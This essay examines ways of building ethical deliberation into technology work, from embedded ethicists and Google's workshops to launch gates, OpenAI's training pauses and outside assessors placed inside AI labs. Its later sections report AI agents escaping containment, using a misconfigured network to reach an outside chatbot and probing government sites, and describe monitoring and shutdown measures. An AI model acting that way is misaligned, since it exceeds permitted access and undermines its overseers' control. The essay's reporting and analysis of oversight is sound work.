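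Another proposal replaces part of the 12-week stay with workshops and uses go-betweens to carry questions among companies, universities and public bodies. It responds to a weakness of the original method, which concentrates on people in one laboratory and tends to miss the funders and competitors who limit their choices. The workshops would take less time, but a researcher who visits for an afternoon is unlikely to hear about technical details such as the cache. Google has gone further, using workshops to teach engineering teams to deliberate for themselves.

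### Ethics teams in medical AI

Ethicists at the Technical University of Munich have promoted a related approach for AI and robotics, called embedded ethics, and have tried it in a four-year robotics pilot. They want ethicists to join a project from the start and work through problems with the developers as they arise. This gives ethicists more room to make their own arguments than the stricter form of STIR does.

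US funding agencies have required something similar in large medical AI projects. For a study published in 2026, researchers examined two of these projects, both consortia of many institutions that assembled data for AI and studied how to use it. They read funding documents and interviewed 17 people, including ethicists, social scientists, computer scientists and an official at a funding agency. The official said that ethics was meant to be "front and center", but other interviewees described something quite different.

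Funders tied continued support to milestones for collecting and sharing data, and the scientists in charge had to answer for meeting them. The goals for ethics were vaguer: the agencies asked for "ethically sourced" data, but one ethicist said that nobody knew what this meant. A project leader could therefore lose funding for failing to deliver data, but it was hard to say what would count as failing on ethics.

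Funding delays also limited what one ethics team could do. The team wanted a community advisory council to comment on how the project collected data, but the money to set it up was not available for a year, and by then data collection had begun. Suppose the project had to collect 10,000 patients' records by the end of that year. Waiting for the council would have meant missing the target, while starting without it would have carried no penalty. Even a leader who cared about the council would have had a strong reason to start.

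Some ethics teams never did the work they had planned because the agency replaced them. When reviewers gave a project's ethics proposal a low score, the agency could bring in a higher-scoring ethics team from a project that had not won funding. The new team inherited goals it had not helped to set and colleagues who had not chosen it. The agency's wish for better ethics work was sensible, but embedded ethicists need to know the project and have their colleagues' trust, which a good score on another proposal does not provide.

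Technical staff came to treat the ethics teams as an add-on to call on when they needed a legal document or a seminar. The researchers coined the word "widget-ization" for this. One team held office hours, and the people who came mostly asked technical questions. Responding to the unexpected is much of the point of having an ethicist nearby, but these projects set aside no time for it. When ethicists did respond to something unexpected, such as a privacy problem in data that the consortium was about to release, they took the hours from the work they had formally promised to deliver.

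Ethicists also complained that data scientists reduced ethics to technical fixes. To some data scientists, ethical work meant removing bias from an algorithm. A bioethicist wanted to ask how the project had collected the data, who had a say in that, and whom the results might harm. Some of the ethicists gave the technical work too little credit, since a less biased model can spare a patient a wrong diagnosis. But removing bias can't settle whether patients should have had a say in how the data was collected, and a team that looks only at bias may think its ethical work is finished.

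Leadership made some difference. One interviewee stayed engaged because the project head made sure colleagues listened. In another case, a data scientist working without an ethicist led the ethics work through hackathons, and his team developed a shared commitment to justice. Having someone with authority who cares about ethics may matter more than having someone with the right job title.

Nearly half of the interviewees were experts in ethics or bioethics, so the study mostly gives one side of several disagreements. It covers only two consortia and cannot show what would have changed if the ethics teams had had more power. Still, the accounts of late funding and data milestones describe specific arrangements that would have made the work difficult even if everyone had got along. STIR's results came from laboratories that had accepted a guest for 12 weeks, whereas ethicists in the consortia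 had to compete with other staff for money and time throughout the project, as they would in a company.

### Closeness and independence

Fisher believed that an outsider could change research only by working with what scientists already wanted. He told his investigators in 2009 that he had nothing against outside or top-down approaches, but that they had been ineffective. He also hoped to disprove the idea that social scientists slow laboratories down.

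Stavrianakis, one of those investigators, came to think that this approach conceded too much. During a study in Basel, he took out a blank protocol sheet more than a hundred times. Once, he discussed an antibiotic with a researcher who wanted to treat resistant infections but knew that few drug companies were investing in antibiotics. Under "alternatives", the researcher suggested producing enough of the drug for clinical trials or approaching cosmetics companies, since it also worked against acne. The change of purpose did not trouble the researcher. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave him a copy, hoping it would prompt further thought. About a week later, the researcher said a large pharmaceutical company had hired him.

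The protocol had recorded the researcher's options accurately, but he already knew them. This seems to conflict with Fisher's finding that every study with frequent use of the protocol recorded a change in practice, but both can be true because a single adjustment anywhere in the laboratory would be enough for a study to count. Together, they suggest that many sessions may pass for each one that changes anything.

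Stavrianakis's deeper objection is that he reflected scientists' thoughts back to them and judged the result by whether their work improved, so he had no position from which to question what the work was for. Fisher himself worried that the STIR investigators might be "simply doing the modern project better". Stavrianakis contrasts STIR with the work of sociologists who collaborated with a French association for people with muscular dystrophy. The patients had their own stake in the research, and the collaboration changed how patients, doctors and scientists saw their roles. The STIR investigators, by Stavrianakis's account, represented nobody outside the laboratory.

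The complaint's point about representation should worry a feed team's users, though the part about what anthropologists get out of collaboration need not. An ethicist who helps engineers imagine what the tenants' group would say still hasn't asked the tenants. They might tell her that they care less about comments than about a new rule that hides posts containing phone numbers, which nobody on the team had thought to mention.

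She may also become reluctant to object. An ethicist who criticises every launch will soon stop hearing about them, and over several months she will probably come to like the engineers and understand their deadlines. Some invented numbers suggest how much reluctance she could afford. Suppose an outside critic notices 10% of the team's harmful choices, objects to all of them and persuades the team one time in ten. The critic prevents 1% of the harmful choices. The embedded ethicist notices 60% and persuades the team 40% of the time when she objects. If she objects to a share x of what she notices, she prevents

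0.6 × 0.4 × x = 0.24x

of them, so she does better than the critic as long as she speaks up more than about 4% of the time.

An embedded ethicist would easily pass that mark on ordinary choices, such as how long to keep a log. She is less likely to pass it on the few questions on which the team's existence depends. If her role is to help the team improve a feed ranked by predicted engagement, she might never argue that the company should rank it some other way. In that case, an outsider who makes the argument would achieve more, even if usually ignored. A company or public funder therefore has reason to support critics outside the team even if the embedded ethicist is doing well.

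Who employs the ethicist also matters. If the feed team's manager pays her, he can end the arrangement when she becomes inconvenient. Another department or an outside body could instead pay her and guarantee her place for a year. She could also have the right to publish her findings, as some outside assessors with staff-like access now do, but the engineers might then tell her less in casual conversation.

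## Can engineering teams learn to deliberate for themselves?

An embedded ethicist can work with only a few teams at a time, and a company with thousands of engineers would struggle to hire enough. It could try to teach its engineers instead. According to a 2023 seminar notice from Princeton University, staff who ran an ethics programme at Google found that technologists were generally eager to discuss their responsibilities but lacked the time, shared vocabulary, useful frameworks and regular occasions to do so.

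Engineers who are willing to deliberate about ethics may still wait for someone else to start the discussion. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which engineers discussed technical matters openly but rarely deliberated about ethics unless someone prompted them. When researchers did prompt them, the engineers often left ethical concerns to managers or the law.

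Google's Moral Imagination programme prompts engineering teams to deliberate. Its staff held more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 people between 2019 and 2025. Moral imagination here means recognising that your own view of a decision is limited and picturing other views that raise new options or concerns. The idea comes partly from the philosopher John Dewey, who described moral deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal" in which people imagine acting on each option and living with what follows.

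*Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that training one engineer may not change what her team does, so the programme trains whole teams. An engineer trained alone returns to colleagues who lack the vocabulary she learned and may worry that the discussion will never end. People also keep following a norm that most of them privately reject, because each assumes that the others accept it. The laboratory researcher who kept a clean coat on his chair until somebody else wore one was in this position.

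### From a story to a commitment

A team lead, product manager or engineer first asks for a workshop. The facilitators meet that person to learn about the project, why the team wants to take part and any tensions within the team. They then write a technomoral scenario, a short story about a future in which technology like the team's has raised an ethical problem. The workshop itself takes one or two days.

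*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete example set in 2034. A Dublin company has learned to steer rain clouds and, with United Nations backing, ends a long drought in a country called Dryland. Six weeks later, heavy rain has washed away topsoil and reduced Dryland's harvests. A region to the southeast is drying out, and farmers in neighbouring Beeland are losing their honeybees. The company had not involved the people of either country in developing the technology.

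A facilitator reads the story aloud without judging it. Participants choose roles, including Beeland's farmers, environmental activists, journalists, a UN spokesperson and the company's engineers. They prepare opening statements and question one another at a mock public hearing. Afterwards they discuss what mattered most to each group, where the groups' interests conflicted and what each should do now. People can probably criticise an imaginary weather company more freely than a product they have spent a year building.

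For the feed team, the facilitators might write a story set in winter, two years after the team reduced the weight on comments and shares. A landlord has cut off the heating in 300 flats, and the tenants' group cannot reach most of its members because its posts no longer spread. One engineer speaks for the tenants. Another speaks for a councillor who left the platform because of abusive comments before the change and has since returned. Because both are represented at the hearing, the story leaves open whether the change was right.

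The team then turns from the story to its own work. The facilitators ask which values are at stake, whose interests the work affects, what the team is responsible for and what it does not know. They offer terms such as fairness and autonomy when these help people explain a worry they already have.

Finally, the team writes "Responsibility Objectives" and puts them into documents it already uses, such as its OKRs (objectives and key results, the targets many technology companies use to plan and judge work) or a product requirements document, which describes what a product must do. The feed team, for example, could promise to compare the reach of 200 small local groups before and after the change, interview ten of their organisers by week six and bring the results to the launch decision. An objective to "consider local groups" would be too vague to commit the team to any of these steps.

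A one-day workshop takes 10% of a two-week sprint but less than 2% of a 12-week quarter. A team would therefore find time for one more easily when planning the quarter than after a sprint has begun.

### Why engineers do or don't take part seriously

People can sit through a day-long ethics workshop without giving it much thought. Lange and colleagues argue that engineers engage when they have "epistemic trust", meaning they find the workshop, its content and its facilitators worth taking seriously. They identify five conditions for this trust.

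| Condition | What engineers need to find | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The discussion bears on decisions they actually make | "This doesn't apply to us" |
| Inclusivity | Junior and non-technical colleagues can safely disagree | Senior people talk and the others stay silent |
| Agency | Ethical questions are theirs to raise and act on | "That's a policy decision" |
| Authority | The facilitators understand the technology | Engineers exchange glances after a mistake |
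| Alignment | Ethical reflection supports the project and connects with it | "We don't have time for this" |

It can be hard to meet all five at once. A facilitator who knows machine learning well wins the engineers' respect, but may accept their view of the problem too readily. A facilitator who challenges everything from the first hour may never win that respect. One facilitator described the right approach as "earning the right to push back". Inclusivity can also conflict with agency, since some quiet participants gave only short, reluctant answers when facilitators called on them.

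Lange and colleagues also list 24 ways in which workshops fail, drawn from workshop materials, facilitators' notes, interviews with facilitators and some participants, and Lange's observation of ten workshops. Several are common in bad training of any kind, such as vague principles or role-play that senior engineers find silly. Others do more to explain why deliberation is difficult in technical teams.

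A single technical error by a facilitator can cause engineers to disengage. Some facilitators offered a superficial version of a machine learning idea as a solution years after researchers and engineers had moved on from it. In one workshop, the engineers rejoined the discussion after a co-facilitator who knew the system better admitted a colleague's mistake and explained why the ethical point still held, but other workshops did not recover.

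Some participants discuss a problem intelligently and then assign it to somebody else. They might say that "legal would need to weigh in" or that users can decide whether to accept the terms. They are sometimes right, since an engineer should not decide alone what the law permits. The facilitators respond by asking what the team still controls. The feed team cannot set the company's policy on political speech, but it can record which groups lose reach and tell the people who set the policy.

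Teams may also agree too early. Those that worked well together sometimes deliberated less thoroughly, because disagreeing could strain relationships. Yet in follow-up interviews, the teams whose members felt most comfortable expressing their views seemed to have developed the most elaborate ethical frameworks. Both findings make sense if getting along with colleagues is different from being able to contradict them.

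In the clearest episode, a senior manager took over a workshop on how his team made decisions. He spoke mainly to the facilitators, and the junior members said little. He presented ethical considerations as justifications for choices already made. During time set aside for silent reflection, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat, where everyone could read them before forming their own.

The facilitators changed the next exercise so that everyone wrote down an answer before anyone spoke. They invited junior engineers to speak by name and gently interrupted when the manager started speaking for others. By the afternoon, the junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged what the manager had said earlier. After the workshop, the facilitators are no longer there to interrupt the manager, but a team could keep at least one of their techniques by having everyone take a few minutes to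 write down a view of a sensitive change before discussing it in the planning meeting.

Deadlines cause a different failure. Teams approaching a major launch tended to put off ethical work when it mattered most, unless a member compared the consequences of an ethical failure with those of missing the date. People at other companies also complained about the pace of work, but these teams postponed ethical work even though they had asked for help with it, and a voluntary workshop does not stop a team's schedule from crowding that work out.

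Even a good discussion may have no effect if its conclusions aren't written into the project's documents. According to Lange and colleagues, workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little lasting effect, while teams that put specific objectives into their OKRs or requirements kept returning to them. Writing the objectives down may not fully explain the difference, because a team that already meant to act would also be more likely to record its intentions.

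Documents can also become obsolete. One team's project changed in a corporate restructuring soon after its workshop, and the team eventually shelved its Responsibility Objectives. A presentation and an internal website the team had made lasted longer, and other teams took an interest in them. This kept people talking about the ethics of the product area, but discussion doesn't come with a date for checking whether the team achieved what it set out to do, as a target does.

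### What the workshops have not established

The people who drew these conclusions also ran the workshops. All seven authors worked at Google for at least part of the research, and three still work there and own shares in its parent company. The authors acknowledge that they did not formally measure outcomes or systematically check whether teams kept their commitments, and that they cannot rule out self-serving judgements. Fisher counted changes in practice across his 30 laboratories, but Google's programme has no comparable count.

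Every team volunteered, so the paper contains no evidence about teams that refused or would have attended only if required. Resentment and shallow participation would probably be worse among those teams. The programme also reached only a small part of Google. Lange and colleagues had reported over 50 workshops by 2023, so the programme seems to have added only about 20 in the next two years.

Google could have run a better test without forcing anyone to attend, by randomly giving half of the teams that applied a workshop immediately and the other half one six months later. People who did not know which teams had attended could then have read the design documents and counted changes made for ethical reasons. If 20% of waiting teams and 50% of workshop teams made such a change, a trial with 70 teams would have had about a 75% chance of detecting the difference. It might easily have missed a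 smaller effect.

Without such a trial, the list of failures is more useful than any claim of success. Facilitators had an interest in reporting success, so their accounts of silence, hostility and forgotten commitments are fairly credible. The facilitators cannot say how often each failure occurs or whether their remedies work, and they present both as hypotheses.

### When ethics has to be good for the product

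The programme tries to win engineers over by presenting ethics as a help to their work. *From Lab to Lifeworld* (2025), Berkeley Lab's notice for a talk by Ben Zevenbergen, one of the programme's creators, describes ethical deliberation as creative and enabling rather than a "restrictive anchor to the past". This is a sensible approach to people who have just taken a tedious compliance course. The description is also often true, since a team that imagines how strangers will use its product may build a better one.

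But this approach shares the weakness of the business case for ethics, because engineers may look only for improvements that would benefit the product anyway. Suppose the feed team has two ways to reduce abuse. One cuts it by 5% and raises comments by 1%, while the other cuts it by 20% and lowers comments by 3%. If the facilitator has just explained that ethics and product goals support each other, the team may choose the first option without anybody arguing for the second, and still feel that it has deliberated.

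Lange and colleagues see this danger. They warn that once people value ethics mainly as good for the product, it may lose its power to challenge the product's direction, and that trust in a workshop could then make existing plans look more legitimate. In principle, their method lets a team ask whether it is solving the right problem, and even abandon an aim, but none of the five episodes they describe ends with a team abandoning one. This doesn't prove that it never happened, because the episodes are only illustrations and a company might be reluctant to publicise a cancelled project.

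Putting commitments into OKRs could make the problem worse. "Interview ten organisers by week six" fits into a quarterly plan more easily than "Stop ordering the feed by predicted engagement", which the team has no authority to do and which might take years to judge. OKRs may therefore help a team remember its smaller commitments but screen out its most serious doubts. To counter this, the facilitators and the team could agree during intake that "we should not build this" is an acceptable conclusion, and name an executive who must respond to it.

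Lange and colleagues conclude that building trust within teams is necessary for responsible innovation but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, since a workshop cannot resolve a conflict between a company's revenue and the public interest. But calling it necessary seems too strong, because a lawyer who declares something a legal requirement can change a product whether or not the engineers trust her. The narrower claim that engineers need trust to deliberate willingly is more plausible.

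### Eight steps for one feature

Ethical Deliberation for Agile Processes (EDAP) is a written scheme that a team can use without a facilitator. Researchers developed it at bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital technology. They thought that developers often settled ethical questions by intuition, and that the views of superiors or the best talkers tended to prevail. A team that wrote down its reasons would let outsiders check them.

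Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues (2020), in *Ethische Deliberation für agile Softwareprozesse*, apply the scheme to an imaginary call centre. Its software already records conversations for staff training. The client now wants the developers to add sentiment analysis, which estimates a speaker's feelings, so that trainers can quickly find aggressive calls. The team works through eight phases:

1. **Describe the system.** The team lists the people who affect the feature or feel its effects, here customers, call-centre workers and training managers, and the technical options.
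2. **Collect the values.** It gathers relevant values from human rights, professional codes and the people on the list.
3. **Look for bias.** It considers bias that exists already, bias that the technology introduces and bias that may emerge in use. The company has a habit of using all the data it legally can to measure its workers, and it once used data illegally.
4. **Find and weigh the conflicts.** The works council, which represents employees, wants privacy, while the training managers want to serve the company's profits. The team sets out its options and gives reasons for preferring one.
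5. **Turn to ethical theory if necessary.** If phase 4 has produced no reasonable answer, the team compares arguments from duties, consequences and professional character.
6. **Reach a judgement.** It decides whether it should build the feature, and whether it wants to. If the answer is no, it goes back to phase 2.
7. **Design the feature.** It works out whether the technology can respect the judgement, and reconsiders the feature if some part of the judgement cannot be built in.
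8. **Verify.** It chooses tests that would show whether the finished system meets the standards.

The phases need not run strictly in order. A fact about accuracy from phase 3, for example, could change both the judgement and the design. In the research that Zuber and colleagues cite, people classified sentiment correctly 85.7% of the time and software at most 77.1%, though those figures date from 2017 and newer software may do better. If 50 out of 1,000 calls were aggressive and the software was right 77.1% of the time about both aggressive and calm calls, it would flag 39 aggressive calls and 218 calm ones. About 85% of the flagged calls would then be calm.

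A manager who treated each flag as evidence against a worker would usually be wrong. The team might therefore require a trainer to listen to a call before anyone discusses it with the worker, and have the software remove names and delete the scores after training. In phase 8, a tester could try to identify workers from the times of their calls. If the tester succeeded, removing the names would not have protected the workers.

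The scheme is better at getting a team to explain a decision than at letting it refuse a feature. A negative judgement in phase 6 sends the team back to collecting values, although the team can still drop the feature in phase 7. Zuber and colleagues leave the final decision to the development team, but a client who has ordered a feature may take the contract elsewhere. The scheme would be more effective if the contract allowed the developers to decline a feature and still be paid for the rest.

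Eight phases also cannot fit into the feed team's twelve minutes per change. In later work, the EDAP researchers accept that most backlog items need no ethical discussion. They suggest that a team that cannot agree on a difficult item in the time available should leave it out of the sprint and return it to the product owner with a note of the disagreement. If 18 of the feed team's 20 changes were routine and took ten minutes each, the four-hour meeting would have half an hour for each of the other two.

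This rule is valuable because it makes delay the default when a team is seriously divided, so the person who wants to ship has to persuade the others. But it also gives teams a reason to agree quickly or to classify an awkward change as routine, and someone still has to recognise which two changes need the half-hour.

The 2020 paper offers a thought experiment but no results from real teams. The project ended in December 2025 and produced several papers and a textbook, Gogoll and Zuber's *Introduction to Ethical Software Development* (2026). bidt's closing summary, *Ethics in agile software development (EDAP)*, concludes that developers need time, responsibility, places to talk and suitable processes as well as good will. It is still unknown whether teams that use the scheme build different software.

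EDAP also lets a team describe other people's values without meeting them. Severin Kacianka, one of its designers, later co-wrote *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka, 2024), which recommends including members of marginalised groups in design teams as well as consulting people outside the team. The paper also cites work showing that frequent interface changes can disrupt some vulnerable users, for whom a team may need longer sprints. The call centre's developers could hardly have worked out from a list of values that a particular group of users needed longer sprints.

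### Datasheets and value sensitive design

Phase 3 of EDAP works only if the developers know something about their data. A datasheet is a structured document that accompanies a dataset and describes why it was made, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. A datasheet for the feed team's training data might record that the data leaves out people who seldom log in, which an engineer would have trouble noticing from the remaining rows.

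Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether such descriptions help. Machine learning engineers, some of whom were given a datasheet, thought aloud while working on a problem with an unfamiliar set of facial recognition data. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily when working out what an issue meant in that case.

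This is better evidence than most ethics tools have, because Boyd compared engineers with and without the tool and followed their thinking during the task. Speaking aloud to a researcher may have made everyone more reflective than usual, but both groups did it, so it does not explain the difference between them. But Boyd studied individuals. In a company, an engineer who notices a problem may still have to persuade a manager who has a launch date to meet. A datasheet can also reveal only what its author knew and chose to include.

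Boyd separates noticing an issue from understanding it and deciding what to do. To help with the later steps, Boyd built a digital guide using value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s. The approach combines three kinds of investigation. Conceptual work identifies the people a technology affects, including those who never use it, and the values at stake. Empirical work studies what people do and care about. Technical work examines how features support or obstruct those values, and builds better features.

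Boyd's guide shows how the conceptual, empirical and technical parts fit together. The conceptual part was the idea that engineers need to understand the particulars of a concern before they can choose a remedy. For the empirical part, Boyd studied how engineers did this with no tool, with a draft of the guide and with a fuller toolkit. For the technical part, Boyd turned the findings into the final guide, which helps engineers think through a concern and find suitable technical tools. Boyd calls this "designing up", because it tries to protect the people a model affects by changing what its builders can do.

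Value sensitive design gives a team good reasons to go and talk to people. But Zuber and colleagues complain that it does not make clear who should deliberate during development, or when. A company that adopts it still has to put the interviews into someone's schedule. Otherwise the team will probably do only the conceptual work, which it can finish in an afternoon at the office.

### When a checklist helps

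Checklists are the cheapest tool, so companies like them and ethicists often distrust them. In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies to design a checklist for fairness in AI. They found that fairness work often depended on a few determined individuals and improvised procedures. A checklist could support those individuals by making their questions part of the normal process, so they no longer had to interrupt meetings to raise them. Practitioners also worried that colleagues would treat it as a set of boxes to tick. The study shows what practitioners wanted from a checklist, but it did not test whether using one made their products fairer.

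Codes of conduct invite similar misuse because their general values cannot settle particular cases. In *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) expect developers to respond to such codes by picking the values that suit them, losing interest, consulting them only after making a decision, or going with their gut. The feed team, for example, could cite "user autonomy" to justify almost any comment weight.

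A team given more prompts still needs judgement. ECCOLA, a deck of cards on ethical issues in AI, lets developers choose the cards that seem most relevant to each round of work. Zuber and colleagues object that a useful discussion then depends on happening to look at the right card at the right moment. Engineers who see the 72-hour cache as a storage problem would probably not choose the privacy card. A fixed set of questions avoids this because the team must answer even those that seem irrelevant, but people may stop reading carefully after many irrelevant ones.

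The wording of a question makes a large difference. A developer can tick off "Have you considered fairness?" without thinking. To answer "Which group has the highest error rate, and what is it?", she has to check the data, and she may find that nobody has measured it. A good question therefore requires a fact about this product and allows "we don't know" as an answer. It also has to come while the team can still change the design, unlike the NeurIPS question about societal impact, and someone has to read the answers.

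A checklist can reasonably replace deliberation when people already agree on what to do. The doctors who followed one for inserting catheters did not need to debate whether to prevent infections. Software teams have comparable tasks, such as deleting test accounts or removing passwords from logs, and deliberating each time would waste time. But people do not yet agree on how much reach a tenants' group should lose so that others receive less abuse. A checklist can make sure that the feed team asks the tenants, but someone then has to weigh their answer against the councillor's.

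## Can launch rules, outside assessors and law make room for deliberation?

A team with a launch date can decide that it has no time for a workshop or a checklist. A launch gate removes that choice by setting a condition that a product or model must meet before release, such as a finished test, a signed review or a waiting period.

Suppose the feed team's company required someone to interview five organisers of small local groups before anyone could change the comment weight. The colleague who has read the angry threads would no longer have to persuade the manager to wait, and the manager would no longer have to explain the delay to executives. A manager who wanted to launch before the interviews would have to request an exemption in her own name.

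The rule also changes her career incentives. In the earlier example, a doubtful launch improved her prospects on average unless blame would hurt more than 50 times as much as the launch would help. If the company catches 90% of launches that skip the interviews, skipping them harms her prospects on average once blame would hurt more than about 1.1 times as much as the launch would help (1/0.9). This works only if exemptions are hard to get, because an executive who signs every request restores the old incentives.

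### Measured dangers and unmeasured worries

Launch rules are easiest to write for things a company can measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that reviews the evidence, so the rules constrain product teams more than executives.

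The framework slowed work in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, then an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities. Without waiting for proof of danger, the company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By contrast, testers of the flattering GPT-4o update could not hold up its launch because they could not show what was wrong.

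However, a launch rule based on measurements catches only dangers that somebody thought to measure. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that qualitative concerns could also block a launch. One internal case comes close to this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited staff trial of a model for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Staff observations were enough to pause the trial, but the failures were visible events, and suspending a staff trial is much less disruptive than delaying a public launch.

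GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September, is a less clear case. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns researchers had voiced, but the model had also done poorly on alignment tests.

A company can investigate testers' worries without giving every tester a veto. In the earlier example, testers felt uneasy about 26 of 100 updates, of which 8 were faulty and 18 were sound. A veto would block the 18 sound ones too. If each flag instead led to a five-day investigation, the delays would total 130 days, or about 16 days for each faulty update investigated. That is reasonable for a model with 500 million weekly users but far too long for a new button. Testers would still miss two out of ten faulty updates, and a manager could weaken the rule by choosing testers who seldom object.

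### Gates before the launch

By the time a model reaches a launch gate, the company has usually spent months on it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a final test also comes too late for safety. It points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development.

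OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes earlier points at which a model needs approval. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary, a model passes through three stages, and a safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before each move.

- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model on computers with no internet connection and monitors all its output. The company does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage.
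- **Staff use.** Employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it.
- **Release.** The model goes through more evaluations, and the most capable models also go to outside testers.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can examine decisions at any stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

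These reviews give people fixed points at which to ask whether to continue, which most engineers lack. But reviewers ask whether a model might escape, deceive people or help someone build a weapon. They could approve a perfectly contained model without asking who would lose work or privacy because of it.

OpenAI also wants teams to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities and behaviours appear as models improve.

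A safety case puts the burden of argument on the people who want to proceed. The feed team could write one for its new comment weight. It might state that no type of local group will lose more than 5% of its reach, give the test results, and list assumptions, such as that groups will keep posting as they do now. The colleague with doubts could then challenge an assumption instead of having to prove harm. But the team that wants the launch would write the document, and it would probably be a poor guide to anything the team had not thought of. Someone needs the time to read it critically and the authority to send it back.

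### Two pauses in one summer

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. It attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. After the two weeks, the largest planned training run and many projects involving Astra stayed on hold until they could meet new security standards.

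Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and they may well have been in preparation already. But the incident clearly affected the timing, since OpenAI also wrote that right afterward it stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

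The other pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent working on a search task had found a misconfigured part of the network and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI looked for the cause and added two independent layers of protection. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report from the time, instead links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI told the Associated Press it expected to pause again.

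In August, OpenAI announced a rule for its most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Most product teams instead carry on until someone shows that there is a problem.

The September incident shows how hard such a rule is to follow. Monitoring software caught the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff overran it by about two hours. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, but only after a person orders it to stop.

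The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition prevents any one company from stopping. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" without an agreement that its rivals would do the same, and its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because, it said, its guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require one. That assurance was hard to accept entirely, because a day earlier Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had noted that Anthropic's models had also breached real systems during tests.

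The evidence is limited in other ways. Together, the two pauses lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI still launched several models in September, because a pause in training does not stop a company from releasing models it has already trained. It is also much easier to justify stopping after a break-in than after a colleague's remark that people seem nastier to each other. According to OpenAI, staff used the time to isolate computers, extend monitoring and test how models behave. The pauses show that a company can set aside weeks for a problem it considers urgent, but not that it would set aside even a few hours to discuss whose interests a model serves.

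### Outsiders with a desk in the building

Launch rules that a company sets for itself depend on the company to follow them. Outside assessors can check whether it does, but until recently they mostly tested nearly finished models from outside. The contracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 also required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can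 require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of the plan. Two of the assessors have published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

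| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Six people with access like an employee's; publishes without a veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
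| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, unpaid; may publish only on released models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions have weakened a report. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it can take a dispute to the board committee, which receives the complete findings. These terms are much better than requiring written approval, because readers can at least be told when the company has withheld something.

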